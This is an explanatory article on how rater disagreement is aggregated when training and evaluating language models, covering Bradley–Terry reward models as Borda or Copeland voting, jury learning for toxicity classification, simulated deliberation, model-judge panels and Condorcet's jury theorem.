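# Jury voting and simulated deliberation as ways to guide and evaluate AI model outputs

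## Disagreement among the people who rate model outputs

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. A model trained only this way produces useless or offensive answers about as readily as good ones, so developers train it further on people's judgments of sample outputs. These people, called raters, often disagree. The usual methods merge their judgments into one label or score for each output, which erases the disagreement. Jury voting instead has a chosen set of raters, or models of those raters, vote on an output. In simulated deliberation, language models play people of different backgrounds who discuss a question before a decision is made.

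### From one comparison to a model's behaviour

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual version. A rater reads a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The most common recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices by a formula:

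P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for changing too much from its original version.

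Suppose six out of ten raters prefer answer A. Fitted to that pair alone, the formula gives A a lead of about 0.4. The lead is the same whether all ten raters were nearly indifferent or six firmly preferred A and four firmly preferred the other answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods assume people's choices reflect a single true reward, apart from some noise. Under that assumption, the difference between the two cases hardly matters. Fitting one score to conflicting choices also amounts to using a particular voting rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one. Many developers even take a majority vote before training, so a six-to-four split enters the data simply as a win for A.

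Developers used majority voting before chatbots existed. To build a classifier, such as a program that flags toxic comments, a developer typically pays several raters to label each example, takes the majority label as the truth and trains on that. This hides disagreement among the raters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result in which a comment toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 once the test properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. Benchmarks also use raters' marks, with an average or a majority deciding which of two language models did better.

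*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much disagreement is lost when individual ratings of chatbot answers are merged into one label. It used the individual ratings behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least 10,000 pairs of answers and at least three raters per pair. A pair counted as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs were contested, and in HelpSteer2 24% were. Reward models trained on these data scored the two answers in a contested pair about as far apart as the two answers in a pair on which raters agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label did not fix this.

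### Slips, knowledge and values

Two raters can disagree because one made a mistake, because one knows something the other does not, or because they care about different things.

Slips are mistakes raters make when they misread a sentence, press the wrong button, or get tired. Researchers can find them by asking the same person the same question twice. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, cite a study in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days to judge pairs of chatbot answers they had judged before. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only the "much better" choices for testing models. Slips fit the definition of noise in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference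 Alignment* (2025), which is unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label. Where slips are random, adding more raters tends to cancel them out.

Differences in knowledge do not cancel out in this way. Xu and Jurgens mention research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic raters. A post containing such language may well have a correct reading, but if three of five raters lack the background to see it, a majority vote returns the wrong one. Adding more raters from the same pool only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The split may show that someone in the group knows something the others don't. Giving raters background material, letting them discuss the post, or giving more weight to people with relevant experience might resolve the disagreement.

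In his 2023 blog post *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, writes that reasonable people with the same information can still disagree strongly because their values differ. His first example is whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke. More votes on that question would measure the division of opinion more exactly, but there is no correct label for them to converge on. Treating the minority as noise settles the question in the majority's favour without anyone having decided that the majority should win.

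Real disagreements about chatbot answers are often more mundane than this. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of contested pairs by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was the most frequent cause, present in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Factual errors and broken outputs accounted for 14% and 24%. Most of the other causes were also matters of taste (format, technical depth, literary style), which work like values here because no further fact would bring the raters to agree. About a fifth of the cases came from unclear prompts. One user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server; one answer described the server and the other produced a command line. Raters who disagreed over that pair may have understood the request differently, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three sources.

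Some ratings do not express a view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies, and found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Someone asked to score a boilerplate greeting may have no preference to report. Such scores are as useless for training as mistaken ones, and asking the same person again could expose both. But most datasets hold only one rating per person per item, so a developer who sees a three-to-two split usually cannot tell whether the raters disagreed, made mistakes or had no preference.

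### The toxicity ratings behind jury learning

Work on jury voting repeatedly uses a dataset from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). It contains 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, rated by 17,280 people in the United States. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The raters also answered questions about themselves, including their age, gender, race and experience of online harassment.

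Gordon and colleagues reduced the scale to a yes-or-no question by counting any rating of "slightly toxic" or higher as toxic. On that question, the raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. If this is the share of rater pairs that disagreed, it is slightly below the 40% that would result from a four-to-one split on every comment.

The figure is a poor estimate of how common disagreement is on the internet at large, because the dataset deliberately over-represents hard cases. Kumar and colleagues chose comments using Perspective, a Google toxicity classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. In a pilot, raters agreed 90% of the time on comments with scores below 0.1, but only about 65% of the time on those between 0.7 and 0.8. The final dataset drew 5% of its comments from the first band and 20% from the second. This makes it useful for testing methods that deal with disagreement.

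Using five raters per comment was also a compromise. In another pilot, with ten raters per comment, the average of the first five ratings was within 10% of the ten-person average for 78% of the comments. A small group can misrepresent a divided pool. If 40% of a large pool would call a comment toxic, a majority of five randomly chosen people will call it toxic about 32% of the time. The comment's label in the training data then depends on who was chosen.

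Mistakes alone would not explain the pattern in the ratings. With other factors held constant, raters who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic compared with those who did not. Raters who regularly saw others being harassed had 0.78 times the odds, possibly because they had grown used to it. These are averages, and Kumar and colleagues stress that no single trait or experience determined how someone read a comment. Xu and Jurgens also warn against inferring an individual's judgment from a group's. Choosing raters by group can change the mix of views in a vote, but it does not guarantee that any one rater will hold the view expected of their group.

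### Four devices and one joke

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about the people of a neighbouring country, and the chatbot drafts one about their supposed stinginess. Some people would find it harmless and others demeaning. A developer might use any of four methods to decide whether the chatbot should tell it.

| Device | Whose judgment | Observed or predicted | Talk before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
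| Rater panel | Real raters, chosen to match a population | Observed | No |
| Modelled jury | Real raters, chosen by stated criteria | Predicted | No |
| Simulated deliberation | People with set backgrounds, played by language models | Predicted | Yes, among the models |
| Language-model panel | The language models themselves | Observed | Not in the basic form |

To use a rater panel, the developer needs people who have already compared this joke, or jokes like it, with a milder answer or a refusal. The developer picks a subset who together resemble a population, such as US adults, and ignores everyone else's comparisons. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, choose this subset by sortition, which is selection by lot under quotas and is also used for citizens' assemblies. Their panel has 145 members and roughly matches US adults on seven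 attributes, including age, education and religion. Every judgment comes from a real person, but the panel provides no judgment of a new joke until its members rate it or a model trained on their choices generalises to it.

A modelled jury can judge a joke that no rater has seen. The developer describes who should fill each of, say, twelve seats, and might reserve four for people with roots in the neighbouring country if the dataset records this. Real raters who match the descriptions fill the seats. A model trained on their past ratings then predicts how each of them would judge the joke, and the predicted votes are combined by majority or average. Gordon and colleagues model individuals rather than groups, so two jurors from the same country can vote differently. Because the raters never see the joke, they can't correct the model if it predicts their votes wrongly.

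Simulated deliberation adds a discussion before the vote. It imitates what political scientists call a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen by lot who learn about a question, discuss it and decide. In Leike's proposal, people of varied backgrounds first deliberate on questions of this kind while the developer records them. A language model then learns to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, politics and moral convictions. For the joke, the developer would run several copies of the model with different backgrounds. One might speak as an immigrant from the country in question and another as a retired comedian. They could agree on a compromise, such as having the chatbot joke about the rivalry between the two countries instead, or they could vote. The developer now relies on the model to predict how people would argue and change their minds,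 as well as what views they hold. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a different method, despite the similar name. In that method, a single model learns the text of a written safety policy and reasons about it before answering, without consulting a group of real or simulated people.

A language-model panel combines the models' own answers rather than reproducing those of particular people. Three models from different developers might each be asked whether the joke demeans a national group. If two answer yes, the panel's answer is yes. The usual rule, given in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026), is to use three or more models and take a majority vote for yes-or-no questions and an average for scores. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single large judge model with such a panel, partly to save money and partly to dilute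 the biases of any one model family. The models do vote, so their votes are observed, but only a comparison with human ratings can show how well those votes reflect human opinion.

### Guiding a model and evaluating it

A developer can use any of these verdicts to guide a model or to evaluate it. Guiding a model means changing what it does, either by training it on the verdicts or by using them to choose among several draft answers. In the second case, a vote against the joke keeps it from the user. Evaluating a model means grading what it has already done, so the same vote lowers the chatbot's score on a test without changing the chatbot. Sana and colleagues use their panel to guide, and Verga and colleagues use theirs to evaluate. A modelled jury could do either, by blocking drafts or counting offensive answers.

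Mistakes in the verdicts cause different problems in training and evaluation. Training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, and Halpern and colleagues warn that this can turn a small error in combining judgments into a large one. In evaluation, mistakes distort the comparison between models. Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges still picked a winner when human raters were split, which counted against chatbots that refused an unsafe request or asked the user what an unclear prompt meant.

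## What voting theory says about averaging, juries and discussion

When a developer fits one score to raters' conflicting choices, the fitting works as a voting rule called the Borda count. Voting theory explains how this rule behaves, when a jury's majority is likely to be right, and what discussion before a vote could change.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Take one prompt with a fixed set of candidate answers, and let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b. Training looks for the scores r that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

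L(r) = −Σ p(a, b) · log σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers. The term σ(r_a − r_b) is the predicted chance that a beats b, so the loss is high when the predicted chance is low for choices that many raters made.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the scores that minimise this loss rank the answers by Borda score. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

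The proof is short. At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss flat, so the derivative with respect to each r_a is zero. That derivative is the sum of σ(r_a − r_b) − p(a, b) over all the other answers b. Setting it to zero gives:

Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(r_a − r_b)

Each answer's predicted wins must therefore add up to its actual wins. If we add the half-win an answer would get against itself to the right-hand side, that side becomes the same function of r_a for every answer. The function rises with r_a, so an answer with more actual wins has a higher score. Only the totals have to match, so the model can be badly wrong about a particular pair.

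Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so they have less freedom to set each score independently than the theorem assumes. As a result, they can violate even the weakest guarantee of the Borda count, that an answer everyone prefers to another will rank above it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can reverse a unanimous preference. The weights that best fit all the other comparisons may put that pair in the wrong order.

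Taking the majority label before training changes the voting rule. Each p(a, b) becomes 1 or 0, so an answer's total is the number of rivals it beats head to head. Ranking by that number is the Copeland rule, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model trained on majority labels follows it. Cleaning the data this way can therefore change which answer wins, though a developer may see it as removing noise.

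### A worse copy that changes the winner

Suppose 100 raters rank three answers, 55 of them in the order A, B, C and the other 45 in the order B, C, A. Answer C is a slightly worse copy of B, perhaps the same text with a clumsy opening. If A and B are the only candidates, A wins 55 to 45 under either rule, but the two rules disagree once C is added.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Head-to-head wins |
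|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 2 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 1 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | 0 |

Borda now picks B, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Copeland still picks A. A reward model fitted to these shares scores B about 0.53 above A, which implies that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. The model gives B a single score, which has to fit both its narrow loss to A and its unanimous win over C, and the win over C raises the score.

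The reversal happens only if more than 65% of raters prefer B to its copy, C. If they split evenly between the two, B would score 0.475 and A would still win. But when there are at least three distinct answers, even copies that raters cannot tell apart can change the result. Each copy gives its original more weight as an opponent, which helps any answer that easily beats the original.

Near-copies are common in training data because language models write the candidate answers and tend to produce many versions of the same few ideas. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward training is sensitive to near-copies. As an illustration, they had a language model write responses to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored descriptions about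 romance highest when trained on the original set, but scored those about art highest when trained on the set with near-copies added.

To fix this, they weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other candidate. Two nearly identical candidates split one region, so together they count for little more than a single answer. Under this method, adding the copies barely changed the scores for the three topics in the Paris test. The developer has to choose a numerical measure of how similar two texts are. The guarantee also assumes that raters value near-copies almost equally. In the example of 100 raters, giving B and C half the total weight between them would still leave B ahead of A, by 0.60 to 0.525, because every rater prefers B to C. Procaccia and colleagues add that their test, which used simulated raters and sharply separated topics, does not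 show how often copies cause problems in practice.

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids much of this because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Every p(a, b) in the data is then already 1 or 0, so Borda and Copeland agree, and any answer that beats all the others in the data gets the highest score. But a win in the data may be one person's opinion. If a different random rater labels each pair in the example, B is the most likely winner, even though a majority of raters prefers A to each rival. B beats both rivals 45% of the time, while A does so only 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). In the remaining 25%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no answer beats both others.

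### Compromise or blandness

The same 100 rankings look different if C isn't a copy. In the earlier example of a user who wants a joke about a neighbouring country, A could be the joke about its people's stinginess, B a joke about the rivalry between the two countries, and C a refusal. Fifty-five raters prefer the stinginess joke, then the rivalry joke, then a refusal. Forty-five prefer the rivalry joke, then a refusal, then the stinginess joke. The rankings haven't changed, so Borda again picks B.

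B is a reasonable choice here because it is everyone's first or second preference, while 45 people put A last. Moving from A to B gives each member of the majority an option one place lower in their ranking, and each member of the minority an option two places higher. The developer of a chatbot that serves everyone from a single model has reason to avoid answers that nearly half its users like least, especially if the majority loses little as a result. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring the answer that no group of raters strongly objects to.

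They also report the standard complaint that Borda rewards blandness, because a cautious answer that many voters rank second can beat a distinctive one that some rank first and others rank low. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes Borda as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. In creative writing, where a reader can ask for another poem, offending some tastes does little harm but dullness does a lot.

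Neither side of this argument can rely on the rankings alone, because they don't show how strongly a rater feels or whether the extra place between B and A reflects a real alternative or a clumsy duplicate. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which ignoring strength of preference harms a minority. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from customers who are mostly well off. The well-off customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. This helps the majority slightly but hurts poorer students a great deal. With only two options, Borda is the same as majority rule, so it doesn't protect a small group with a strong interest.

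Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 55 supporters of the stinginess joke pretended to prefer a refusal to the rivalry joke, B's score would fall from 0.725 to 0.45 and A would win. Paid raters who judge isolated pairs have little chance to coordinate this, but an organised group giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

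One remedy is to collect more than one comparison from each rater. With only one per person, a developer cannot distinguish indifference from strong but opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two per person can be enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. The developer could then choose openly between maximising average satisfaction and protecting those who would be worst off.

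### When a larger jury is more likely to be right

A court jury has to settle a question of fact, whereas the discussion so far has been about reconciling preferences. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority can be trusted with such a question. Suppose there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if p is above one half, a majority of an odd number of voters is more reliable than one voter, and its reliability increases toward certainty as the group grows. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used the result to argue for wider participation in public decisions.

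For n voters, the chance that a majority is correct is the sum of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

| Accuracy of each voter | Three voters | Nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| 0.45 | 42.5% | about 38% |

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves that adding two voters to an odd-sized group makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter's chance of being right, p, is above one half, and less likely if p is below one half. The new voters can change the result only when the existing majority is a single vote and they both vote against it. If both are right, they correct a wrong decision, and if both are wrong, they overturn a right one. The first case is p / (1 − p) times as likely as the second.

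The theorem quantifies how random mistakes tend to cancel out in a larger group while missing knowledge does not. If only 45% of a rater pool would recognise a coded threat in a post, a majority vote of nine raters is right about 38% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 raters only about 16%.

Independence can fail even when every voter is competent. If nine raters with accuracy 0.7 all take their opinion from the same news article, their majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single rater. Real groups usually fall somewhere between copying and independence, and *More, better or different?* (2024) reviews versions of the theorem for voters who depend on each other or differ in accuracy. Dependence lowers a majority's accuracy in some cases but not others, according to which errors coincide. When voters share misconceptions, adding more voters brings little new information.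 This is a serious concern for panels of language models, whose errors often overlap.

The theorem does not apply to disputes over values, because they have no correct answer for a voter to find 70% of the time. On such a question, a 55% majority among a million people is no more correct than one among a hundred. Many judgments of chatbot answers mix questions of fact and value. A rater judging a medical answer might consider both whether the dose is right, which has a correct answer, and whether the tone is too blunt, which may not. A developer who asks raters only which answer is "better" cannot apply the theorem to the factual part alone.

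### Reliable advisers still disagree

A split vote is tempting evidence that a question has no right answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that it is weak evidence. They keep all of Condorcet's assumptions and ask how often a user would see the advisers divide, with at least two on each side. For K advisers, where K is at least four and q = 1 − p, the probability is:

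1 − q^(K−1) · (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) · (Kq + p)

Five raters who are each right 70% of the time split three to two on 44% of questions, even when each question has a right answer and every rater is fairly good at finding it. More accurate raters can still split, but it takes a larger group before a split becomes likely. Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet they visibly split about 61% of the time.

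As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a wrong majority among K advisers shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K, while the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like p^K. The two rates are equal when p = 4q, which means p = 0.8. Above 0.8, the correct majority approaches certainty faster. Below 0.8, the split does, and it eventually becomes the more likely of the two. This happens with 6 advisers at accuracy 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75. The two events overlap, so a panel can easily be both split and right.

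A narrow majority is still less likely to be right than a wide one. Before anyone sees the votes, 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time have a 93.8% chance of producing a correct majority (counting a tie as half right). If they split eight to six, the chance that the eight are right is 84.5%. It is therefore sensible for a user to become modestly more cautious after a close vote.

These figures apply to a single question on which all advisers are equally accurate. Average accuracy over many questions can mislead. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions with the same average accuracy, 0.7. Accuracy is 0.7 on every question in the first set, while the second is an even mix of very hard questions (0.51) and fairly easy ones (0.89). With 14 advisers, splits are more common than correct majorities in the first set but less common in the second.

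Unexpected agreement can also be a warning. In a simulation of 14 advisers, each 70% accurate, a strong tendency to err together made the panel unanimously wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in twenty million for independent advisers. Someone who sees only the votes cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right.

### Majorities that go in circles

With three or more options, majority voting can fail to produce any winner, even if each voter has a perfectly consistent ranking. Three people vote on what the chatbot should do:

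| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Stinginess joke | Rivalry joke | Refusal |
| Ben | Rivalry joke | Refusal | Stinginess joke |
| Carla | Refusal | Stinginess joke | Rivalry joke |

Carla would rather have no joke, but if the chatbot tells one, she wants it to be the one the user asked for. Ana and Carla prefer the stinginess joke to the rivalry joke, Ana and Ben prefer the rivalry joke to a refusal, and Ben and Carla prefer a refusal to the stinginess joke. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, which is called a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle.

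No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, since the first option would need to score above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives all three the same score, and Copeland's method credits each with one win. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can represent human preferences only if those preferences contain no such cycle. Under their probabilistic model of preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of candidate answers grows, even with three raters. Real preferences have more structure than that model, so the result shows that cycles can occur at scale, but not how often they do.

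When there is a cycle, different voting rules can choose different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three established rules produce three different winners from the same rankings. Cycles also mean that adding a near-copy of one option can change the winner under Copeland. If three equal groups of raters replace Ana, Ben and Carla, and a second rivalry joke is added that nobody can tell from the first, the stinginess joke beats two options instead of one and wins under both Copeland and Borda. Another approach is to pick an answer at random with carefully chosen probabilities, as in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). In the three-person example, each option would get a one-in-three chance. That treats the voters equally, but a user who asks twice may get a joke the first time and a refusal the second.

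### How discussion could remove a cycle

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla talk before voting and come to see the question as one of how much offence to risk. The options then lie on a line, with the rivalry joke between the stinginess joke and the refusal. Carla still prefers the refusal, but she now sees the options in this order and so ranks the rivalry joke second. The rivalry joke then beats the stinginess joke, because Ben and Carla vote for it, and beats the refusal, because Ana and Ben do. This removes the cycle, although all three have kept their first choices.

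Their preferences are now single-peaked, which means the options can be ordered along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority cycles cannot occur when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line. If the voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The middle voter and everyone further right prefer it to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. Likewise, the middle voter and everyone further left prefer it to any option on its right.

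Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion has this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They argued that people who deliberate need not agree on an answer, as long as they come closer to agreeing on what the question is about. Their data came from Deliberative Polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after they receive balanced briefing material, discuss it in moderated groups and question experts. For each set of options, they looked for the ordering that made the largest share of participants' rankings single-peaked, and compared that share before and after discussion.

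The share generally rose, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Agreement on the options themselves did not generally increase, so the effect was not simply due to people adopting the same view. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates among real people under favourable conditions. It is weaker evidence for the effect of discussion alone, because the participants also read briefings and heard experts, support that strangers exchanging opinions in a chat window do not have.

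Whoever frames the debate can also create a shared dimension. A briefing that presents the joke as a question of offence may lead people to ignore whether it is funny or whether the user asked for it. Their preferences would then be single-peaked because they had left out those other considerations. Single-peakedness also doesn't rule out hostility, since two camps at opposite ends of a line produce no cycle, however far apart they are.

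### Sharing facts without copying opinions

In theory, discussion also helps by sharing information. If one rater in five knows what a slang term means and explains it, the other four can judge the post correctly. In the jury theorem, this raises p, the probability that each rater is right. If p rises from 0.45 to 0.7, the probability that a nine-person majority is right rises from 38% to 90.1%, provided people still make their remaining errors independently.

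People who have discussed a question may not make independent errors, because they have heard the same arguments and may defer to the same confident speaker. If nine people are each right 70% of the time and vote independently, without discussion, their majority is right 90.1% of the time. If they instead talk until they all share one opinion, that opinion has to be right more often than that for discussion to improve on the vote. If each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 38% of the time, so the shared opinion has much less to beat. Discussion can therefore help most when someone in the group knows something the others don't, and it can do the most harm when the members are already competent and independent.

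Herding can happen even among sensible people. Suppose people who are each right with probability 0.7 announce their views in turn, weighing earlier views against their own and sticking with their own when the evidence is balanced. If the first two agree, the third has reason to go along with them even when inclined the other way, and so does everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their views cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. The first pair to agree is right with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. More speakers will not improve on that, because their announcements no longer reveal what they privately thought. A majority vote among nine people who wrote their answers down separately would do better. Language models can go wrong in a similar way. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which a simulated consensus of peers led models to abandon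 correct answers.

Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed evidence that people who lean the same way before a discussion tend to lean further that way afterwards. They hear more arguments for the side they already favour, and they may adjust their stated views to fit in. Deliberative Polls counter this with random samples, balanced briefings and trained moderators, and a private survey at the end reduces the pressure to conform. A developer could use these safeguards and also record everyone's vote before the discussion. If the group then changes its mind, the developer can check whether someone supplied a relevant fact or the minority gave in to the majority.

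## Jury learning: predicting how each rater would vote

Gordon and colleagues introduced the modelled jury and called their method jury learning. After the ratings have been collected, a developer can choose whose votes count. They built and tested the method on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset.

### Filling the seats

The developer fills in a sheet for each seat on the jury, which has twelve seats by default, like a US court jury. The developer might specify only a woman for one seat and a Black man with conservative views for another. For each seat, the program picks a rater at random from those who match the sheet and predicts that person's score for the comment on the dataset's five-point scale, from 0 to 4. The jury's score is the average of the twelve predictions, and a score of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more makes the verdict "toxic".

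A different draw of raters could give a different verdict, so the program draws many juries to the same specification (100 in the tests) and takes the median of their average ratings, called a median of means. The developer also sees how the juries split, for example if 85 called the comment toxic and 15 did not.

Taking the median protects the verdict against a few bad predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 4 for a woman who would give a 0, which raises the average of any jury she sits on by a third of a point. If hundreds of women could have filled her seat, she sits on few of the 100 juries and the median hardly changes. If only eight raters match the sheets for four seats, she sits on about half of the juries, and the error can change the verdict. The median doesn't correct an error that affects a whole group. If the model scores every woman 0.3 too low, the average of every jury with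 six women is 0.15 too low, and so is the median.

Averaging scores also gives weight to strong feelings. If nine jurors would score a comment 0.6 and three would score it 2.4, the average is 1.05 and the comment counts as toxic, although nine jurors put it below the threshold. A majority vote, which jury learning uses when the labels are categories, would label it non-toxic. The aggregation rule may matter as much to a minority that feels strongly as the number of jury seats it gets.

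### Predicting one juror's score

A streaming service faces a similar problem when it predicts how a viewer would rate a film. It uses the viewer's past ratings and those of people with similar tastes. Jury learning has to work from the comment's text because a new comment, unlike most films, has no ratings yet.

Gordon and colleagues joined BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, to a recommender network. BERTweet turns a comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for comments with similar content. The recommender network learns another embedding for each rater and others for the groups that rater belongs to, such as a gender, a race or a political affiliation. Two parts of the network then combine all these embeddings. One multiplies them together, so it can represent combinations such as a particular rater's reaction to comments about religion. The other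 is an ordinary neural network that can pick up less regular patterns. The output is the score that rater would probably give.

The model includes group embeddings because most raters supplied only about 20 ratings. If a person's scores typically fall about a point from their own average, 20 ratings are enough to estimate that average to within roughly 0.2, and so to tell a strict rater from a lenient one. But perhaps only one or two of the 20 comments were about religion, too few to show much about how the person judges that subject. The group embeddings let the model use ratings from other people with the same traits, and the rater's own embedding lets it predict where the rater differs from them. Gordon and colleagues warn that a model can rely too much on the group ratings and replace an unusual person's views with those of their group.

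### Juries that change with the comment

The make-up of a jury can depend on what it is judging. In one example, six seats stay the same for every comment. The other six go to women if the comment contains #metoo, and to Black jurors if it contains #blm. This resembles academic peer review, where an editor picks different reviewers for each paper. However, somebody has to write the rule that sorts comments by subject, and that rule can be wrong. A hashtag rule would miss most comments about sexual harassment. Gordon and colleagues suggest that software for grouping texts by topic could sort the comments instead.

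A developer can also ask how different the jury would have to be for the verdict to change. Let p_k be the number of seats that group k has now, p*_k the number it would have on the altered jury, and s_k the predicted score for the group. To turn a "not toxic" verdict into a "toxic" one, the program looks for whole numbers p*_k that

minimise Σ (p_k − p*_k)², subject to Σ p*_k = 12, p*_k ≥ 0 and (Σ p*_k · s_k) / 12 > 1

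Suppose eight jurors come from a group with a predicted score of 0.6 and four from a group with a predicted score of 1.5. The average is 0.9, below the threshold of 1, so the verdict is that the comment is not toxic. Each seat that moves from the lenient group to the strict one adds 0.075 to the average. Moving one seat raises it to 0.975, and moving a second raises it to 1.05, which changes the verdict. If both groups had scores below 1, no allocation of seats would make the comment toxic. Because the formula squares the change in each group's seats, it favors spreading the changes out when there are more than two groups. Taking two seats from one group adds 4 to the sum, while taking one seat from each of two groups adds 2.

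If a platform removes someone's post, they could use this search to learn whether the decision depended on who was on the jury. But the result is only as accurate as the predicted scores, and the search assumes that all members of a group would give the same score.

### How close the predictions came

The main test used 5,000 comments that the model had not seen in training, with 24,545 individual ratings. The raters did appear in the training data. Gordon and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted score and the rater's actual score. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the same data with the same text encoder. It makes one prediction per comment, whoever the rater is.

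| Model | All raters | Black raters | White raters | Asian raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Jury learning with group traits only | 0.81 | – | – | – |
| Jury learning with traits and rater identity | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Group traits account for 0.09 of the improvement, and adding the rater's identity accounts for another 0.20. The ordinary classifier's error was 35% higher for Black raters than for Asian raters, and jury learning cut that difference to about 5%.

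Part of the gain may come from accounting for how strict each rater is overall. Kumar and colleagues had already found that adding a fixed correction for each rater, up for strict people and down for lenient ones, made predictions much more accurate. A model can learn this correction without learning which comments a person objects to. The correction would still improve a jury's verdict, but that improvement would not show that the model had learned why one juror objects to a religious insult and another to a racial one.

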